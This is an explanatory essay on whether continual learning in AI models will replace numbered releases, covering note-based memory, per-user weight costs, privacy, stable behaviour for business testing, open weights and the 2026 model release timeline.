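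These are promising results on small models. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model 1.3 billion, though the researchers also added Hope's memory blocks to an existing model with 8 billion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said in *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article on the news site Transformer, that Hope was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less". The tests didn't show whether Hope could learn new skills in a real job. Ali Behrouz, Hope's lead researcher, also doubted that the method was enough.

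Knoche wrote that no leading model had this ability yet, but he expected the techniques to reach one before long. Some people in the industry made bolder forecasts. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence continual learning would be easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel had called it a huge bottleneck that would take more than a few years to overcome. The researcher Nathan Lambert expected ordinary scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method.

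With less than a month of 2026 left, whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as satisfying. His prediction looks likely to fail if it requires a leading general assistant that publicly learns from each day's work by changing its weights. In July, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* still described language models as having weights "frozen in time" after training. He was much closer if an assistant can qualify by keeping good notes instead.

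### The case that notes are enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a February 2026 essay by HunterJay, argues that storing notes as text counts as continual learning for most practical purposes. An agent would always keep short memories, such as "this company prefers German", in its context, and would leave longer documentation on disk until it needed it.

The essay estimates how long the short memories could keep growing. Suppose a model's context holds 1 million tokens and it needs half of that for the task in hand. If it does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of memories, the space lasts

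(1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

By the time a model's notes fill the available space, the developer may have released a better model. The new model inherits the notes, condenses them and carries on. HunterJay considers 1,000 tokens per task very high, because most memories could point to a document. At 1,000 tokens a day, a space of 500,000 tokens would last 500 days.

Today's models aren't very good at writing notes for fresh copies of themselves. To write a useful note, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, then predict how that copy will read the note. HunterJay suggests training this skill directly. The model would finish a task and write notes, a fresh copy would attempt another task with those notes, and the reward would depend on both results, with a penalty for length. About 89% of the second tasks would be similar to the first, 10% would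 be unrelated and 1% would be identical. The unrelated tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply, which the agents tested by Dabas and colleagues often failed to do. HunterJay has not tried the method.

A commenter on the essay objects that some skills don't fit into notes. A model can learn the rules of chess from its context, but notes won't make it play like the best humans if it couldn't already. HunterJay replies that a model could write down its mistakes and the reasons for them, so that each new copy played better than the last. That would surely help a beginner, but a strong player also recognises good positions at a glance and would struggle to write down how. Many jobs involve some skill of this sort.

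### Inventing new fields

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a more ambitious kind of learning in mind. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes him comparing it to what humanity has done since 30,000 BC, "inventing new fields, and then still more new fields" that build on them. The AI system would have to do this without any human input.

Byrnes believes that language models can't do this at all. He argues that even if he is wrong, they would have to update their weights. Models struggle with large amounts of interrelated material when nothing like it was in their training data, and if an AI system had invented several new sciences, its context would consist entirely of such material. HunterJay's 500,000 tokens of memory would hold about six novels' worth of text, which leaves little room for centuries of science.

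A frozen model that solves a hard problem in an existing field doesn't refute Byrnes's argument, because people had already developed most of the concepts it used. But the argument rules out only a sealed system that runs for centuries on fixed weights, and few companies are likely to want one. HunterJay's agent gets new weights every time the developer releases a successor. If scientists and their AI systems publish a new theory this year, people at the developer can choose to include it in the next model's training data, and the knowledge then reaches the weights through an ordinary release.

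Continuous updating matters more if a research project produces new ideas faster than releases can incorporate them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls it plausible that readable notes will be enough to automate most office jobs, while the hardest problems, such as cancer research, may need weight updates without a fixed limit. That would favour keeping continually learning models private and releasing snapshots of them to the public.

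### What it costs to give everyone different weights

A company that wants its model to learn from use can update one set of weights for all its customers or give each customer a separate set. Separate sets keep one customer's feedback from affecting another's model, as Gwern's personal models would, but they cost more to run.

To produce each token, a processor has to read the model's weights from its memory. When many people use the same model, the processor can read the weights once and apply them to everyone's requests together, which engineers call batching. Weights that belong to one person serve only that person. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* estimated the cost using a chip that reads 8 terabytes a second and costs about $3.40 an hour. For $10, a company gets about 10,600 seconds of the chip's time, and

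(8,000 gigabytes per second × 10,600 seconds) / 1,000,000 tokens ≈ 85 gigabytes per token.

If each user had 85 gigabytes of personal weights on top of a shared model, reading those weights would cost about $10 per million tokens. If 100 people shared the same weights and used them at the same time, the cost would fall to about 10 cents per million tokens. These estimates exclude the cost of training the personal weights.

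A $20 monthly subscription would cover 2 million tokens. A business might find the same price reasonable. An agent that produced 10 million tokens a day for 250 working days would cost $25,000 a year on this estimate, and Knoche notes that companies pay more than $200,000 for a senior engineer. He therefore expects weight-based learning to appear first in checkpoints made for one company, or in updates that the developer computes once and shares among many users.

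Small adapters are much cheaper. A personal adapter of 100 megabytes would add about one cent per million tokens by the same calculation. But an adapter that small may not have room for everything a new profession requires. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can correct the recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

Frequent releases also force customers to retrain custom weights for each new model, because the weights usually work only with the model they came from. Another commenter on the essay thinks this is why companies don't make more specialised models, such as one for law, then one for a particular country's law and then one for a single firm. General models are improving so fast that specialising them is hardly worth the effort. If progress slowed, custom weights would stay useful for longer and more companies would pay for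 them.

### Privacy and stable behaviour

Shared weights are cheaper to serve, but they make customers' data harder to keep private. If a developer trains everyone's assistant on one law firm's documents, the assistant might repeat something from them to a rival firm. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects many businesses to refuse such training for this reason. The commenter suggests filtering out sensitive material but doubts the filter would work well.

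Giving each customer separate weights would keep one firm's secrets from another. It would also make deletion simple when a customer leaves, because the developer could delete the whole checkpoint. Removing what the model learnt from one employee's messages would still be much harder than deleting notes, because the developer would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat all the later training without those messages.

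Businesses also need a model to stay the same after they have tested it. Stathopoulos and Smith (2026), in *This Week in AI*, advise organisations to test models on their own work as the models' abilities change. An insurer that has spent a month checking how an assistant reads claims will want it to work the same way next month. If the model were updated continuously, the insurer would have to keep repeating its tests or trust the developer's. People who use a chatbot for recipes have less reason to care, and may prefer one that keeps improving. A developer could serve both groups by offering fixed checkpoints to businesses and updating the model in its consumer app more often.

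### Competition and open weights

Competition could push developers towards continuous updating or keep them on numbered releases. If continual learners were much better at valuable work, a company that sold only frozen models would lose customers, whatever it thought about the risks. If they were only slightly better, customers might care more about the stable behaviour and lower prices of frozen models.

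Open-weight models, which anyone can download, add to the pressure. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that once continual learning is widespread, someone will release an open-source agent with no limit on how far it can change. If that agent were much more capable than more restricted systems, the large companies would have a reason to drop their own restrictions.

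Open weights make fixed versions more durable, because a developer can't update or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. A hospital that wanted an unchanging model could keep one for ten years, though it would miss every later improvement and security fix. Even if the large companies stopped offering fixed versions, customers who needed them could still use open-weight models.

### What companies released in 2026

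The leading developers kept naming and numbering their models throughout the year. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 in January to GPT-5.5 by May, and its releases came faster in the autumn. The dates below come from Last Week in AI (2026) and Mowshowitz (2026), *AI #195*.

| Date | Developer | New models |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 28 September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
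| 29 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| By 19 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| By 19 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| By 19 November | Google | Hydrogen and Neon |

Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 5.5 by the end of September. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with a new version after seven days, then replaced that version within about seven weeks. A customer who had trained custom weights for the first Sol would have had to retrain them twice in two months.

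A week is far too short to train a large model from scratch. OpenAI may have continued training the same model, or prepared two versions in parallel. Either way, the short interval isn't evidence that the model was learning from its users in between.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closest to announcing continuous learning. According to Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a retailer's blog post, Grok 4.20 entered public testing on 17 February with what the company called a "Rapid Learning Architecture", which would improve the model every week from real use. Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026) adds that earlier Grok models did not change after release, and that the new system was supposed to improve without full retraining.

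Neither account shows that users' conversations changed the model's weights each week. xAI could have updated the instructions or the software around the model, or trained an ordinary new checkpoint after reading complaints. It also labelled a second test version on 3 March, with five specific improvements, which looks like a conventional release. Later Grok models still had version numbers.

Releases could soon become more frequent. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report that AI has dramatically accelerated development at Anthropic, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. If AI systems do more of the training and testing of their successors, a company could produce more versions in a year without letting any of them learn from users.

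### A short interval still leaves a version

HunterJay writes that if the gap between releases shrank from 50 days to a day or an hour, the result would be the same as continual learning. That may be true of what the assistant knows, but frequent releases and continual learning can still differ in how much testing each model gets.

If a full set of tests takes two weeks, a company can still release a new model every week by testing two candidates at once. Each model will have passed all its tests before anyone uses it, but it will be two weeks old at release. A weekly release can therefore be better tested than a monthly one, if the monthly one is released before its test results are in. Live training like Cursor's can't overlap tests this way, because each update depends on the one before.

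A version is any set of weights that stays the same long enough for someone to save and identify it, so even Composer's unnamed checkpoints count. Continuous updating eliminates versions only if the live weights never stop changing or the company keeps no copies.

Based on the evidence of 2026, general assistants will most likely combine growing memory with more frequent releases over the next few years. This approach needs no new method, and it avoids most of the cost of separate weights and some of the problems with deletion. Continuous weight updating should spread first in narrower products like code completion, where feedback is plentiful and one set of weights can serve everyone. Companies may also run continual learners privately, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice unless the companies disclosed it or a regulator asked.

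Version numbers could stay in use after they stop referring to fixed versions, as some ChatGPT names already have. Customers who rely on stable behaviour therefore need to know whether a name always refers to the same checkpoint and how long that checkpoint will remain available.
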